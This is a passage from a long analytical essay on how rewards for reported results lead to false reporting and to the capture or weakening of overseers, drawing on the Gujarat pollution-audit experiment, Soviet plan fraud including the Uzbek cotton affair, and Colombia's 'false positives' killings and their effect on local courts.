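| Random assignment and central payment | 1,000 | 20,000 | Yes, with a bribe above 1,000 |
| Back-checks as well | 8,000 | 20,000 | Yes, with a bribe above 8,000 |
| Accuracy pay as well | 8,000 + 17,500 = 25,500 | 20,000 | No |

A plant that stood to lose 30,000 rupees could still afford a bribe under all four rules, so the model doesn't predict that lying will stop completely.

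The changes also depend on each other. Duflo and colleagues argue that an auditor who got higher pay without any checks would probably keep the money. If he faced back-checks but the plant chose its auditor, he would still profit from a reputation for leniency. They introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed.

### Honest reports and somewhat cleaner plants

Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, but they still did so sometimes. For particulates, they put 39 per cent of plants in the band just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent for the engineers.

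Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old rules. This difference is hard to explain just by the new scheme attracting more honest firms. It seems a firm could be fairly truthful at one plant and make up numbers at another in the same season, depending on who paid it.

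Reported pollution was higher under the new rules from the start, and it jumped again when accuracy pay began. The second jump suggests that accuracy pay had its own effect, but this evidence is weaker because accuracy pay began at the same time for every plant under the new rules.

The improvement in the first year doesn't quite fit the table, in which bribes remain profitable until the last change. Most plants may have had less to lose than the example assumes, or bribing a stranger may be much harder than paying your usual auditor his usual fee. Tirole's theory supports the second explanation. Neither side can take a secret deal to court, so they need some other reason to trust each other, and a long relationship provides one.

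Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. In *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, J-PAL (a network of economists that includes the four who ran the study) puts the reduction at 28 per cent. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

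But the share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants did nearly all of the cleaning up, probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor. When an inspector found a plant at less than one and a half times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70 per cent.

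The average reduction also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the estimate fell to about 0.11 standard deviations. They think the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had long records of violations. Even so, the evidence that auditors became more honest is stronger than the evidence that the air and water became cleaner.

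### Capture as the starting point

A captured auditor isn't by itself evidence that anyone has escalated or wanted power. In the hypothetical hospital, the managers captured the auditor only after they had falsified the waiting list and silenced a nurse. A plant in Gujarat could end up with a captured auditor without any such steps. It needed an audit, looked for a cheap one, and got an auditor who depended on it for work.

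The plants didn't gain much power from this either. They could get a pass on their pollution reports, but nothing in the study suggests that they could use the auditors for anything else. They also didn't control the board, which had cut off the utilities of about 10 per cent of them at least once in the year before the study. This probably made the reform much easier, because the board could replace the payment rule without the plants' consent. According to J-PAL, the board had approached the researchers because it knew the audits were unreliable. It would be harder to fix an overseer who works inside the company he checks, as Fannie Mae's internal auditors did, or a court that someone has deliberately weakened.

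The results fit the idea that incentives cause capture better than the idea that certain people progress from small abuses to larger ones. Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a comparison of two school districts. However, the experiment varied the auditors' incentives, not how much the people running the plants wanted power.

Plants that lost their friendly auditors kept submitting audits at about the same rate as plants under the old rules (70 per cent in each year, compared with 74 and then 64 per cent). The dirtiest ones cleaned up, which suggests that complying was cheaper for them than fighting. But the study didn't measure whether plants turned to worse tactics, such as lobbying or trying to bribe inspectors, and two years may be too short for either to show up. The industry's lawsuit is the clearest attempt to get rid of an overseer, but it was open and it failed,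 and a factory owner could sincerely object to paying for a report that nobody read.

Collusion could also undo the improvement over time. Tirole notes that a special police corps to check the police doesn't solve everything, because someone has to check that corps too. In Gujarat, the engineers who did the back-checks had little reason to protect anyone, because they came from colleges that never audited these plants, but Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that they might start colluding with the auditors if the system ran for longer.

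### What became of the reform

The board's leadership approved changes to the audit scheme in 2012, according to 3ie, an organization that helped fund the study. The revised scheme followed in January 2015 and cited the study's results. Since March 2015, software has assigned auditors to plants at random across the state, so neither auditors nor board officials can choose who audits whom. Plants still pay for the audit, but at a fixed price.

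The experiment led to policy unusually directly, but adopting the reforms didn't test the result again. J-PAL says the board adopted the study's reforms, yet the only ones it describes in the statewide scheme are random assignment and the fixed price. It doesn't mention back-checks or accuracy pay, or report whether audits have stayed accurate since 2015. There doesn't appear to be a published replication of the experiment.

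Members of the same team later tested a market in emission permits in Surat, at plants with devices that send live readings to the regulator. J-PAL reports that emissions fell by 20 to 30 per cent relative to plants under the ordinary rules. This approach relies much less on an auditor's honesty. But because it changed the price of polluting as well as the monitoring, the experiment doesn't show whether the audit reform lasted.

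India's national government adopted part of the idea in August 2025. Its new Environment Audit Rules provide for random assignment of auditors, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*, and are supposed to supplement the regulators' own monitoring. The National Productivity Council, a government body, will certify auditors and monitor their performance, according to Deccan Chronicle's *National Productivity Council To Act As Designated Agency For Environment Audit*.

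India's government has since allowed registered private auditors to visit plants and check that they follow pollution rules. Hindustan Times' *Indian govt amends environmental guidelines to slash industrial red tape* reports that environmentalists fear this could give industry free rein. Assigning auditors at random would remove one reason for that fear, since a plant couldn't pick a lenient one. But Duflo and colleagues' argument implies that even a randomly assigned auditor will be tempted to make up readings if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking samples.

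## Soviet production targets and the Uzbek cotton affair

Soviet officials often had reason to prefer a false number, because their superiors judged them by the same totals as the factories and farms they supervised. The pollution board in Gujarat, by contrast, wanted accurate readings and helped get them.

From the end of the 1920s, almost every Soviet organization worked to an output target. The Politburo, the committee that ran the Communist Party, set the priorities. Planners turned these into quotas for ministries and regions, which divided them among individual factories and farms. A factory's quota was usually a sum in rubles at fixed prices, and a farm's was a weight or volume of produce. Drawing on interviews with Soviet emigrants, the economist Joseph Berliner estimated in *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957) that a factory director who fell one percentage point short in a month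 lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 per cent of his basic salary, and sometimes much more. Harrison (2010), in *Forging Success*, compares the emigrants' accounts with files from the Soviet archives.

### Hidden machines and easy quotas

A director couldn't count on his supplies arriving, and the planners might suddenly raise his quota, so he protected himself by keeping more machines, materials and workers than he declared. He had to hide the surplus because it was illegal and because planners who knew about it would have put it to use. In 1952 a textile factory near Vladimir met its plan with machines it wasn't supposed to have. In 1958 a cotton farm in Uzbekistan planted undeclared land, which made its yield per hectare look higher. The factory and the farm did produce the cloth and cotton, but their productivity figures were false.

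Berliner thought a manager's first priority was to get a low quota, before he decided how much output to produce and how much to fabricate. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) point out in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* that a firm generally knows more than the planner about what it can produce, so the manager was in a good position to bargain. The planner's obvious remedy was to ask for at least as much as the factory had made the year before.

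This remedy creates a new problem, the ratchet effect, in which good results raise next year's target. Weitzman (1980) writes in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* that planners almost everywhere base future targets partly on current results, so a manager has to weigh a reward now against a harder target later.

Suppose a factory can make 110 tons in a normal year but only 105 if its coal arrives late. Its target is 100 tons. The director gets 1,000 rubles for meeting the target and 20 rubles for each ton above it, and next year's target will equal this year's output. The table shows what happens if the coal is late in the second year.

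| Director's choice | Year 1: target, output, bonus | Year 2: target, output, bonus | Total bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make as much as possible | 100 tons, 110 tons, 1,200 rubles | 110 tons, 105 tons, nothing | 1,200 rubles |
| Hold back | 100 tons, 101 tons, 1,020 rubles | 101 tons, 101 tons, 1,000 rubles | 2,020 rubles |

The director who holds back earns 820 rubles more than the hard-working director, and the state gets 13 tons less. If the coal had come on time, the hard-working director would have earned 2,200 rubles and come out ahead. So holding back is a kind of insurance against late coal, and in this example it pays if the chance of a delay is above 18 per cent.

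Weitzman models the choice over many years. In a simple version, the director gains *b* rubles for each ton above the target and loses *b* for each ton below it. Each year the planners close a fraction λ of the gap between target and output, and the director discounts future income at a yearly rate *r*. An extra ton earns him *b* now, but the higher targets that follow cost him *b*λ/(*r* + λ) in present value, which leaves him with *b*·*r*/(*r* + λ). If *r* is 10 per cent and λ is one half, he keeps only a sixth of the initial reward.

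As in Atlanta's schools, a fake success raised the next target just as a real one did, which discouraged large exaggerations. In 16 frauds for which Harrison found the reported figure, no manager claimed less than 100 per cent of the plan, and the median claim was 100.9 per cent. Managers could earn generous rewards for beating the plan, but most of those who lied claimed only to have met it.

(Capitalist firms can have the same problem, as Bhaskar notes in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*.)

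### Who had to be in on a fraud

Russians called the fictional goods that a manager added to his output report *pripiski*. Emigrants told Berliner and later researchers that small additions were common but that large ones were rare because somebody was always checking. Most of these emigrants had held junior jobs, though, and they often knew of frauds only secondhand.

Harrison used two sets of official records that weren't meant for the public. One contains summaries of 59 of the 160 trials that followed a secret decree of July 1946 against false reporting. The other contains 88 cases from 1943 to 1962 in which the party's control commission, which investigated misconduct by party members, found fraud. The average fraud hid a shortfall of about a quarter of the plan in the trials and 22 per cent in the party cases.

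These averages don't prove the emigrants wrong, since large frauds were probably more likely to reach a court or Moscow. Harrison thinks vast numbers of small frauds went unrecorded. His argument relies partly on surveys of scientists, in which 2 per cent admitted to making up data and 34 per cent to lesser offences. Soviet factory managers were in a very different position from scientists, but it would be odd if the managers had told only big lies.

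A factory usually couldn't fake its output alone, because its customer needed the goods to meet a plan of its own and would notice that they hadn't arrived. A Soviet buyer who went along with the false report had to do without steel or potatoes, whereas the auditor in the collusion described in the last section only had to write down a false reading. The buyer therefore needed a promise of later delivery or a share in the scheme.

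Tank Factory no. 255 in Cheliabinsk reported that it had met its plan for August 1943, but it didn't finish August's production until the middle of September. By the end of September it was 44 per cent short for that month as well. Instead of exposing the factory, the provincial party secretary told the director to catch up by 5 October. On 2 October the factory reported that it had fulfilled 100.3 per cent of its plan. The minister then congratulated it on winning third prize in a national competition, and the workers, who knew they hadn't earned it, started grumbling. Harrison thinks this is probably how the fraud came out.

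In November 1960, officials in Ovruch, a rural district of Ukraine, arranged a sale of potatoes that didn't exist. They gave farms receipts for 2,000 tons, to be delivered in the spring, and the state procurement office paid 340 rubles a ton, or 680,000 rubles. A farm that failed to deliver would have to buy its potatoes back at the shop price of 700 rubles a ton. There were no potatoes in the spring, so the farms paid 1.4 million rubles. On paper, the farms had met their plan and the procurement office had bought and sold 2,000 tons at the proper margin, but the farms had lost 720,000 rubles and workers in eastern Ukraine didn't get their potatoes.

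Schemes like the one in Ovruch, in which buyer and seller were full partners, involved more than 12 people on average, though two huge cases raise that figure. The party cases overall averaged about five people, and the largest involved 76. The supplier's superiors in local government, the local party or the ministry made up about 20% of the people party investigators blamed, but only about 5% of the accused in the trials.

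Harrison also argues that a conspiracy has a best size. It needs to include the people who could otherwise expose it, but not so many that one of them might talk. Conspiracies of three to five people are scarcer in the trial records than he would expect, which he takes as a sign that they usually escaped. This evidence is fairly weak, because it assumes that the true sizes follow a particular smooth curve, and the scarcity is less clear in the party's files.

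### Why officials were lenient

Courts could punish managers harshly for lying about the plan. In the trials of 1946 and 1947, most of those convicted went to prison, and four received death sentences. After allowing for the size of the fraud, each additional defendant was associated with about five more months in the average sentence and more than an extra year in the ringleader's. Harrison's data cover only about 50 trials and have many gaps, but they suggest that the authorities objected to the conspiracy as well as the false reporting.

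But this crackdown was tiny for a country of 200 million people, and it faded within months. In normal times the party handled frauds itself, and four out of five of its cases ended in a transfer to another post or something milder. Investigators considered prosecution in only about one case in seven. Harrison found no relationship between the punishment and the size of the fraud.

Harrison gives several reasons for this leniency. Experienced managers were scarce, and Stalin had learned from the terror of the 1930s how damaging it was to destroy them. Managers also had to break some rules to get anything done, so a superior often couldn't tell whether a manager had lied to enrich himself or to keep the factory running. And the plan might have been impossible, in which case punishing a manager, whether he had admitted missing the target or lied about it, would raise the question of who had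 set it.

A superior had a further reason not to look for false reports, since they improved his own record. A provincial party secretary won promotion by reporting that the factories and farms in his province had met their plans. If he exposed a false report, he turned a success into a failure and might have to explain why he hadn't noticed it earlier. He gained little by exposing it unless somebody else was about to. The secretary in Cheliabinsk wanted the tanks actually built before Moscow found out that they were late.

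Stalin tried to get around this by giving a few agencies, including the statisticians, the police and the control commission, the job of telling him the truth. It worked only partly. The control commission still considered how useful an offender was to the party, and people who reported their bosses could expect retaliation, which the authorities did little to prevent.

### Meat in Riazan

Even top leaders could have a stake in false figures. In 1958 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, began a campaign to match American meat consumption per person by 1965, which meant raising deliveries from 8 million tons to more than 20 million. Aleksei Larionov, the party chief of Riazan province, made enormous promises, Khrushchev publicly endorsed them, and other provinces followed. Farms slaughtered their breeding animals and even horses, while officials recorded future deliveries as complete and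 counted the same meat more than once as it moved between provinces.

One province could meet its plan by buying meat from its neighbours, but not all provinces could do this at once. The shops stayed short of meat, and in January 1961 the scandal became public. Larionov shot himself. The control commission apologized for not telling the party's Central Committee about warnings it had received of false reports in farming.

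Harrison argues that the lying may have done some good. To meet more of his promise honestly, Larionov would have had to slaughter even more animals, leaving less meat for later years. When a target is impossible, a superior who ignores the fraud may be protecting the public as well as himself, though he cannot show it.

### Six million tons of cotton

A similar campaign in Uzbekistan lasted much longer. According to Cucciolla's doctoral thesis, *The Crisis of Soviet Power in Central Asia* (2017), planners demanded six million tons of raw cotton a year from the republic in the five-year plan that began in 1976. Sharaf Rashidov had led the Uzbek Communist Party since 1959, and his elite's political survival came to depend on reaching the target, no matter what it took. Leaders in Moscow left local networks largely alone in return for loyalty, and Rashidov acted as the go-between.

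A decree that the Uzbek party's leaders issued in June 1986, quoted in *Legitimation through Self‑Victimization* (Cucciolla 2017), gives the fullest account of how the fraud was funded. According to the decree, officials invented 4.548 million tons of cotton between 1978 and 1983, and the state paid farms 2.866 billion rubles for it. The decree says that about 1.178 billion of this supposedly went on wages and that a significant part of the money went on bribes to officials. It also accuses Rashidov of filling key posts with relatives and friends. Unlike in Ovruch, where the farms had paid to keep the deception going, Moscow was paying for the nonexistent cotton, and some of that money bought the silence of people who might have reported the fraud.

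Rashidov had died in 1983, and his accusers had reasons to blame a dead man. The figures also vary. The decree's total works out at about 760,000 tons a year, or an eighth of the target, while Cucciolla reports another estimate of 270,000 to 340,000 tons a year. This may be because some figures count raw cotton and others count the cleaned fibre, which weighs about a third as much. Cucciolla puts the total loss between 1976 and 1983 at almost four billion rubles. In *Qoralash*, a study of how the Soviet press covered the scandal, Brown writes that the false reports went on for decades.

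Serious investigations began after Leonid Brezhnev died in 1982, under his successor, Yuri Andropov, who was campaigning against corruption. Andropov had less to lose than Brezhnev from admitting that cotton reported under Brezhnev did not exist. Investigators from the central prosecutor's office and the KGB worked quietly at first. In 1984 the purge spread through the Uzbek party, and by January 1985 it had removed 40 of the 65 provincial party secretaries. Officials sent in dozens of letters denouncing one another, often anonymously, and used the campaign to settle political scores. From 1986 Moscow sent hundreds of mostly Russian officials to take over senior posts.

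Officially, the affair involved more than 20,000 people, and one estimate that includes indirect involvement is over 58,000. The most prominent defendant from Moscow was Yuri Churbanov, Brezhnev's son-in-law and a former first deputy interior minister of the Soviet Union, who received a twelve-year sentence in 1988. Two investigators, Telman Gdlian and Nikolai Ivanov, became famous for pursuing senior figures and later accused members of the Central Committee of colluding with an "Uzbek mafia".

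### Was the investigation political?

In 1989 the Soviet Union's deputy prosecutor general accused Gdlian and Ivanov of extorting confessions, including by torture. The same year the Uzbek government set up a commission to review the cases, and it worked with the republic's supreme court to clear almost 3,500 prisoners. By then many Uzbeks saw the affair as an attack on their nation. One provincial party chief called it "a small genocide, a 1937 in the period of perestroika", comparing Mikhail Gorbachev's years of reform with the worst year of Stalin's terror.

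The people who said this had a political interest in saying it. Islam Karimov, who took over the Uzbek party in 1989 and became president in 1990, belonged to an elite that had risen under Rashidov. Cucciolla shows that he restored Rashidov's reputation, pardoned people convicted in the affair and used the story of Uzbek suffering to justify his own rule. Karimov complained that thousands of innocent people had suffered, but even he conceded that "not all of them were convicted in vain".

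The fraud was real, but investigators seem to have chosen what to examine for political reasons and sometimes used abusive methods to get evidence. The Russian historian Rudolf Pikhoia described the investigation to Cucciolla as "demonstrative terror" meant to tighten control over the republics. Karimov asked why people remembered only Rashidov when so many of Brezhnev's other associates were living in peace. That is a fair question, and a leader who wanted to punish one republic's officials could have found false reports in plenty of others. Cucciolla returned to the subject in *The Last Purge* (2026), which treats the affair as both an anticorruption purge and a crisis in Moscow's relations with Central Asia.

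An overseer who finally investigates misreporting may also be seeking power. Soviet leaders in Moscow tolerated the false cotton figures while they needed Rashidov's loyalty, and exposing the fraud later gave them a reason to replace his people with their own.

### Relief from the planners or control over them

Most Soviet managers seem to have wanted relief from the planners, such as a lower quota, a few spare machines and a report showing that they had met 100 per cent of the plan. Harrison counts autonomy among their goals, along with money and promotion, but his cases don't include a factory director who tried to take over a planning office or choose who ran it. The schemes between buyers and sellers look especially defensive, since the records contain no mention of private gain and Harrison thinks the schemes served careers and team reputations. Some attempts at control would be absent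 from his sources, however. Bargaining for an easy quota was ordinary business, so it wouldn't have led to a fraud investigation, and a director with a friendly local investigator might never have appeared in Moscow's files.

Cheating could also leave a manager with less power. Soviet officials collected compromising evidence, or *kompromat*, about one another, and superiors often liked to promote people with something to hide because they were easier to control. A director who faked his production figures gave the party secretary who covered for him power over his career.

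The clearest cases of officials seeking more than relief from their targets involved those who already had authority over the rules. In 1959 the city government of Cheliabinsk illegally cut its own construction plan, failed to complete even the reduced plan properly, and shared out a million-ruble bonus for meeting it. The next year the city's leaders accepted as finished 36 apartment blocks that lacked floors, plumbing and in some cases roofs. When the press complained, the provincial party defended the people responsible.

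The fraud in Uzbekistan may have gone further still. If the 1986 decree is right, money paid for nonexistent cotton was used to bribe officials whose goodwill was useful for much more than cotton. But Rashidov had run the republic for 17 years before the six-million-ton plan began, and Moscow had helped to build the patronage system around him, so the fraud could have paid for a network that already existed. According to Cucciolla's thesis, only part of the corruption investigators uncovered in the republic involved cotton, which means much of it can't have been meant to protect the harvest figures.

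## Body counts and local courts in Colombia

The Colombian case tests more directly than the Uzbek cotton affair whether gaming leads to attacks on overseers. From about 2003 to 2008, Colombia's army rewarded soldiers and officers for killing guerrillas, and some of them murdered civilians and reported them as guerrillas killed in combat. The local prosecutors and judges who could expose them weren't part of the army, so economists could check whether courts got worse where officers had the most to gain.

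Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues (2020), in *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives*, found some signs that Colombian army officers who were rewarded for body counts also weakened local courts. Their evidence that the rewards led soldiers to murder civilians and report them as guerrillas is stronger.

### Rewards for reported deaths

Álvaro Uribe won Colombia's presidency in 2002, after decades of war with left-wing guerrillas and several failed peace processes. The army grew from about 160,000 soldiers that year to about 430,000 by the end of the decade. Soon after Uribe took office, the army began informally rewarding units for combat kills with leave, medals and better chances of promotion. In November 2005, a secret army directive added a schedule of payments for killing or capturing members of armed groups.

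The directive allowed at most 15 rewards for top leaders but set no limit for low-ranking fighters. A unit didn't need a superior's approval before an operation, and it could justify a killing with intelligence it gathered afterwards. The rewards were meant for civilian informants, but the directive didn't explicitly exclude soldiers, and some soldiers received them.

One soldier told Philip Alston, a United Nations investigator, that his unit received 15 days' leave for a killing, and that soldiers tried to earn leave before important holidays. Another soldier, who had witnessed as many as 25 of the murders, described a sergeant who won a trip to the United States for a human rights course and continued the killings after he returned.

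Colombians call these murders "false positives". Soldiers abducted people or lured them away with false job offers, killed them and planted weapons on their bodies. Some of the staging was careless. One victim's boots were on the wrong feet. Soldiers had placed another victim's fingers on the trigger of a gun that, according to forensic tests, hadn't been fired. On the Caribbean coast, most victims were young rural men whom soldiers chose because they were poor and vulnerable, according to El Cronista's *Colombia dicta primera sentencia restaurativa contra exmilitares por crímenes de guerra*.

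The same unit could decide who was a guerrilla, kill him and report the result. Local prosecutors were supposed to investigate combat deaths, and judges took over if anyone alleged foul play. But Alston cited estimates that as many as 98.5 per cent of alleged killings by the security forces went unpunished.

### What the peace tribunal has found

The Special Jurisdiction for Peace (JEP) is a tribunal Colombia created after its 2016 peace accord. It has most recently counted 7,961 victims of "false positive" killings between 1990 and 2016, according to El Espectador's *JEP eleva a 7.961 las víctimas de falsos positivos* (2026). An earlier and better-known figure, 6,402, covered only 2002 to 2008. Blu Radio's *Son 7.837 casos* reports that the tribunal has since added more years and sources, including almost 1,000 reports from victims, and expects the total to keep rising. A representative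 of the victims' mothers says soldiers have testified to more than 10,000 killings.

Uribe objects that the new total includes years when he wasn't president (Panza, 2026, *Expresidente Uribe reaccionó a 7.837 falsos positivos y arremetió contra Iván Cepeda*). The total does include those years, but the older figure covers a period almost entirely within his presidency.

In some regions, most of the kills the army reported were murders. JEP (2025) examined 796 combat deaths that 19 units on the Caribbean coast had reported between 2002 and 2008, and found that 604 (76 per cent) were unlawful. In the Huila region, JEP (2023) found that 192 of 264 combat deaths reported between 2005 and 2008 were unlawful. These units may have been among the worst, so the shares may not hold for the whole army.

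On 19 November 2026 the tribunal named ten retired generals as among those most responsible. According to Caracol Radio's *Mario Montoya y otros dos generales en retiro no aceptaron responsabilidad* (2026), it found that soldiers had murdered 2,702 people in 1,625 incidents between 2002 and 2008, 856 of them in 2007. The total is well below 6,402, apparently because it covers only the killings that this part of the inquiry has documented. The tribunal described an unwritten policy that treated combat deaths as the main measure of success, and said that commanders ranked units by their kills. It found different local patterns of murder, to which senior commanders contributed, rather than a single criminal organization.

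The decision isn't a conviction. Seven of the generals must now say whether they accept responsibility. The other three have said they won't accept it, and the tribunal has sent their cases to its prosecution unit. One of the three is Mario Montoya, who commanded the army from 2006 to 2008.

The tribunal has convicted people of lower rank. In September 2025 it sentenced twelve former members of the La Popa Battalion who had accepted responsibility for 135 killings, according to Sur's *Más allá de sus contradicciones la JEP avanza en lograr justicia*. Comisión Colombiana de Juristas' *Boletin 90* notes that the judgment describes how commanders helped plan and cover up the crimes. Comisión Colombiana de Juristas' *La primera sentencia adversarial de la JEP* (2026) covers the tribunal's first judgment in a contested case, which went against Publio Hernán Mejía, a retired colonel.

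### Why an officer might want a weaker court

Acemoglu and colleagues extend Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of competing tasks to an officer who can raise his score in two ways. Good effort produces dead guerrillas. Bad effort produces dead civilians whom he reports as guerrillas. His reward is:

reward = salary + πs × (real kills + α × false kills)

Here s measures how steeply the army rewards reported kills, and π measures how much the officer cares about the reward, for example because he needs it for promotion. Multiplied together, πs is what he has at stake in each extra reported kill. The last term, α, is a number between 0 and 1 that can be read as the chance that a false report passes. Where local courts are good at investigating, α is low. (In the full model, the kills enter as logarithms.)

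Both kinds of effort are burdensome for the officer, and doing more of one can make the other harder or easier. Luck also affects the results, and he dislikes risk. Some civilians die by accident in real operations, so good effort can produce false kills too.

The model predicts that steeper rewards increase both real and false kills, especially among officers who care more about promotion. Weak courts should make the increase in false kills larger, but not necessarily the increase in real kills. This difference helps test whether the civilians were killed by accident as the fighting intensified. If they were, weak courts would make real operations more rewarding, because accidental civilian deaths would also count towards the score. Guerrilla deaths should then also rise more where courts are weak.

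The paper's Proposition 2 is about the court itself. If α rises a little, more of the officer's false kills count, and each is worth πs to him, but his reward also depends more on luck. He gains overall if he isn't too averse to risk or if luck doesn't matter much. Any gain increases as rewards get steeper, and it increases faster for an officer with more at stake in promotion.

In the model, the officer can't influence the court. But Acemoglu and colleagues infer that an officer with enough power may try to weaken the court if he or she would benefit from it being weaker.

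### An example with a threshold

The example below isn't from their paper. It simplifies the model by leaving out accidental deaths and assuming that neither kind of effort affects the cost of the other. It also lets the officer weaken the court at a fixed cost.

Suppose that an amount *a* of bad effort costs the officer ½*ca*², so that each further false kill is harder than the last. It earns him πsα*a* on average, and he does best by choosing *a* = πsα/*c*. That leaves him ½(πs)²α²/*c*, minus a penalty of ½(πs)²α²ησ² for risk, where η is his dislike of risk and σ² is how much luck affects the number of false kills. If α rises from α₀ to α₁, he gains:

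gain = ½(πs)²(α₁² − α₀²)(1/*c* − ησ²)

Suppose *c* is 1, ησ² is 0.2, and the officer can raise α from 0.2 to 0.8, perhaps by having a witness threatened or a prosecutor transferred. He then gains ½ × 0.60 × 0.8 × (πs)², or 0.24(πs)². Suppose also that the effort and the risk of being caught reduce his payoff by 6.

| Stakes (πs) | Bad effort with the court intact | Gain from weakening the court | Gain minus cost | What he does | Bad effort he ends up choosing |
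|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.96 | −5.04 | Leaves the court alone | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 3.84 | −2.16 | Leaves the court alone | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 6.00 | 0 | Either | 1.0 or 4.0 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 8.64 | 2.64 | Weakens the court | 4.8 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 24.00 | 18.00 | Weakens the court | 8.0 |

While the court is intact, gaming rises smoothly with the stakes. But the officer gains nothing overall by attacking the court until πs reaches 5, and he gains at every level above that. Once he has weakened the court, he games four times as much as he would if it were intact.

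Someone who watched the stakes rise from 2 to 4 would see gaming double and no attacks on the court. They might conclude that this officer games his numbers but has no interest in controlling judges. They would be wrong, since he wants exactly the same things at 4 as at 6. (Whether this reasoning applies to AI systems comes up later.)

The gain from attacking the court grows with the square of the stakes, so if the army doubles πs, the cost of an attack has to quadruple to remain a deterrent. At πs = 10, the cost would have to be at least 24.

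The gain also depends on how weak the court already is. Raising α from 0.2 to 0.5 is worth 0.084(πs)² to an officer, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 is worth 0.156(πs)², nearly twice as much. An officer who has already weakened the court therefore has more reason to do it again, which is one way that escalation could lead to more escalation. But α can't go above 1, so if Colombian officers really did get away with 98.5 per cent of their murders from the start, they had little left to gain from attacking the courts, though some of that impunity may have come from earlier attacks.

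The threshold exists only if even a small attack on the court carries a substantial risk for the officer. If he could weaken the court slightly at almost no risk, he would do a little of it even at low stakes. A death threat probably does carry a large risk, because a single one can land him in prison, but being slow to hand over files probably doesn't. Officers also differ in how much they have to lose, so attacks on courts across a whole army might increase gradually as the stakes rise, even if each officer has a sharp threshold.

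### Where the murders increased

To test the model, Acemoglu and colleagues followed 893 municipalities from 2000 to 2010. They took their data on killings from a database kept by a Jesuit research centre, which uses press reports and information from local organizations, especially the clergy. The figures below are yearly averages per municipality.

| | 2000–2002 | 2003–2008 | 2009–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
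| Incidents in which the state killed civilians and reported them as rebels | 0.010 | 0.132 | 0.007 |
| Incidents in which the state killed real rebels | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.058 |
| Share of brigades led by colonels | 10.6% | 22.4% | 44.3% |
| Share of complaints about officials that concerned the courts | 7.1% | 6.9% | 7.0% |

Incidents of false kills rose about thirteenfold while the rewards were in place, but incidents of real kills hardly changed. The number of rebels killed fell from 1.27 to 0.87 per municipality per year.

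The study compares colonels with generals because colonels had more to gain from good results, which the model represents as a higher π. The army had grown so fast that it ran short of generals and put colonels in charge of brigades. To become a general, a colonel needed the approval of Congress, and there were few posts for generals. The army had almost ten times as many battalions, which colonels lead, as regular brigades.

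False kills increased more where colonels led more of the brigades, and also where the courts had drawn a larger share of complaints in the late 1990s. Real kills didn't increase more where the courts were weak, which counts against the idea that the civilians were killed by accident.

After 2008 these differences disappeared, even though colonels led a larger share of brigades than ever. The differences should have lasted if they arose only because colonels were less experienced than generals or worse at controlling their troops.

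The effects of rank and courts were fairly small, though. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that there would have been 6 to 7 per cent fewer false kills if generals had led every brigade, and about 10 per cent fewer if every municipality had had courts as good as the best. Neither change would have made much difference to the number of guerrillas killed. Most of the increase in false kills was nationwide, and the study can't separate the effect of the rewards from that of everything else that changed in those years. The timing suggests that the rewards may have mattered much more than rank or courts.

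Acemoglu and colleagues don't call their estimates causal. Colonels led less than 1 per cent of brigades in 2003 and 2004 and about 30 per cent in 2005, so the result for colonels comes mostly from the last four years of the rewards. That result is smaller and statistically insignificant if the regression doesn't control for other characteristics of the municipalities, such as poverty and past guerrilla attacks. The model implies that places with both colonels and weak courts should have had the worst outcomes, but the estimate is too imprecise to show whether they did. The database also uses a conservative count of 1,513 victims between 1988 and 2011, far below the tribunal's.

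The Eleventh Brigade shows more clearly how a commander's career could matter. A Colonel Borja, who led a special unit there, confessed to 57 false positives. He said that the brigade's commander, also a colonel, wanted to top the army's ranking by kills, set kill targets and advised subordinates on how to claim rewards for false kills. Officers who missed the quota lost their posts. When a general took over the brigade, he investigated the unusually high number of kills and fired Borja. Reported kills fell from 181 to 60 a year.

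That general had less to gain from a high ranking, but generals weren't necessarily more honest than colonels. If the tribunal is right about the ten generals, men at the top of the army created much of the pressure on colonels.

### Did the courts get worse under colonels?

Acemoglu and colleagues measured the quality of a municipality's courts by dividing complaints against court officials by complaints against all public officials. They then tested whether this share rose more under colonels while the rewards were in place.

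The share of complaints that concerned the courts rose by 1.5 percentage points more in municipalities where colonels led every brigade than in those where generals led them all. The average share was about 7 per cent, so this is an increase of roughly a fifth. Removing outliers raised the estimate to 2.4 percentage points, or roughly a third. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce either estimate.

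This is the result to expect from Proposition 2, but the evidence is weaker than those numbers suggest. In 2002, before the period of rewards, the courts in municipalities with more colonels already differed from the rest, with a coefficient of −0.025. This earlier difference, called a pre-trend, suggests that the two groups of municipalities were already diverging and might have continued to do so without any rewards. Acemoglu and colleagues say it makes them "a little cautious".

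The pre-trend disappears when they remove the outliers, which they say caused it. But they define outliers as the 5 per cent of observations that fit their regression worst, so the choice of which evidence to ignore depends on the regression. If the regression allows for a separate effect in 2009, the main estimate falls to 0.010, which could easily be chance, although it stays at 0.018 without the outliers.

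Complaints also measure attacks on courts only indirectly. Where soldiers murdered more civilians, more families would have asked prosecutors for help, and an overworked office could draw complaints even if no officer had interfered with it. The share would also rise if people complained less about mayors or the police. But people who feared the army might not have complained at all, in which case complaints would understate the damage. Because the national share stayed at about 7 per cent throughout, the finding is only that courts under colonels got worse relative to other courts.

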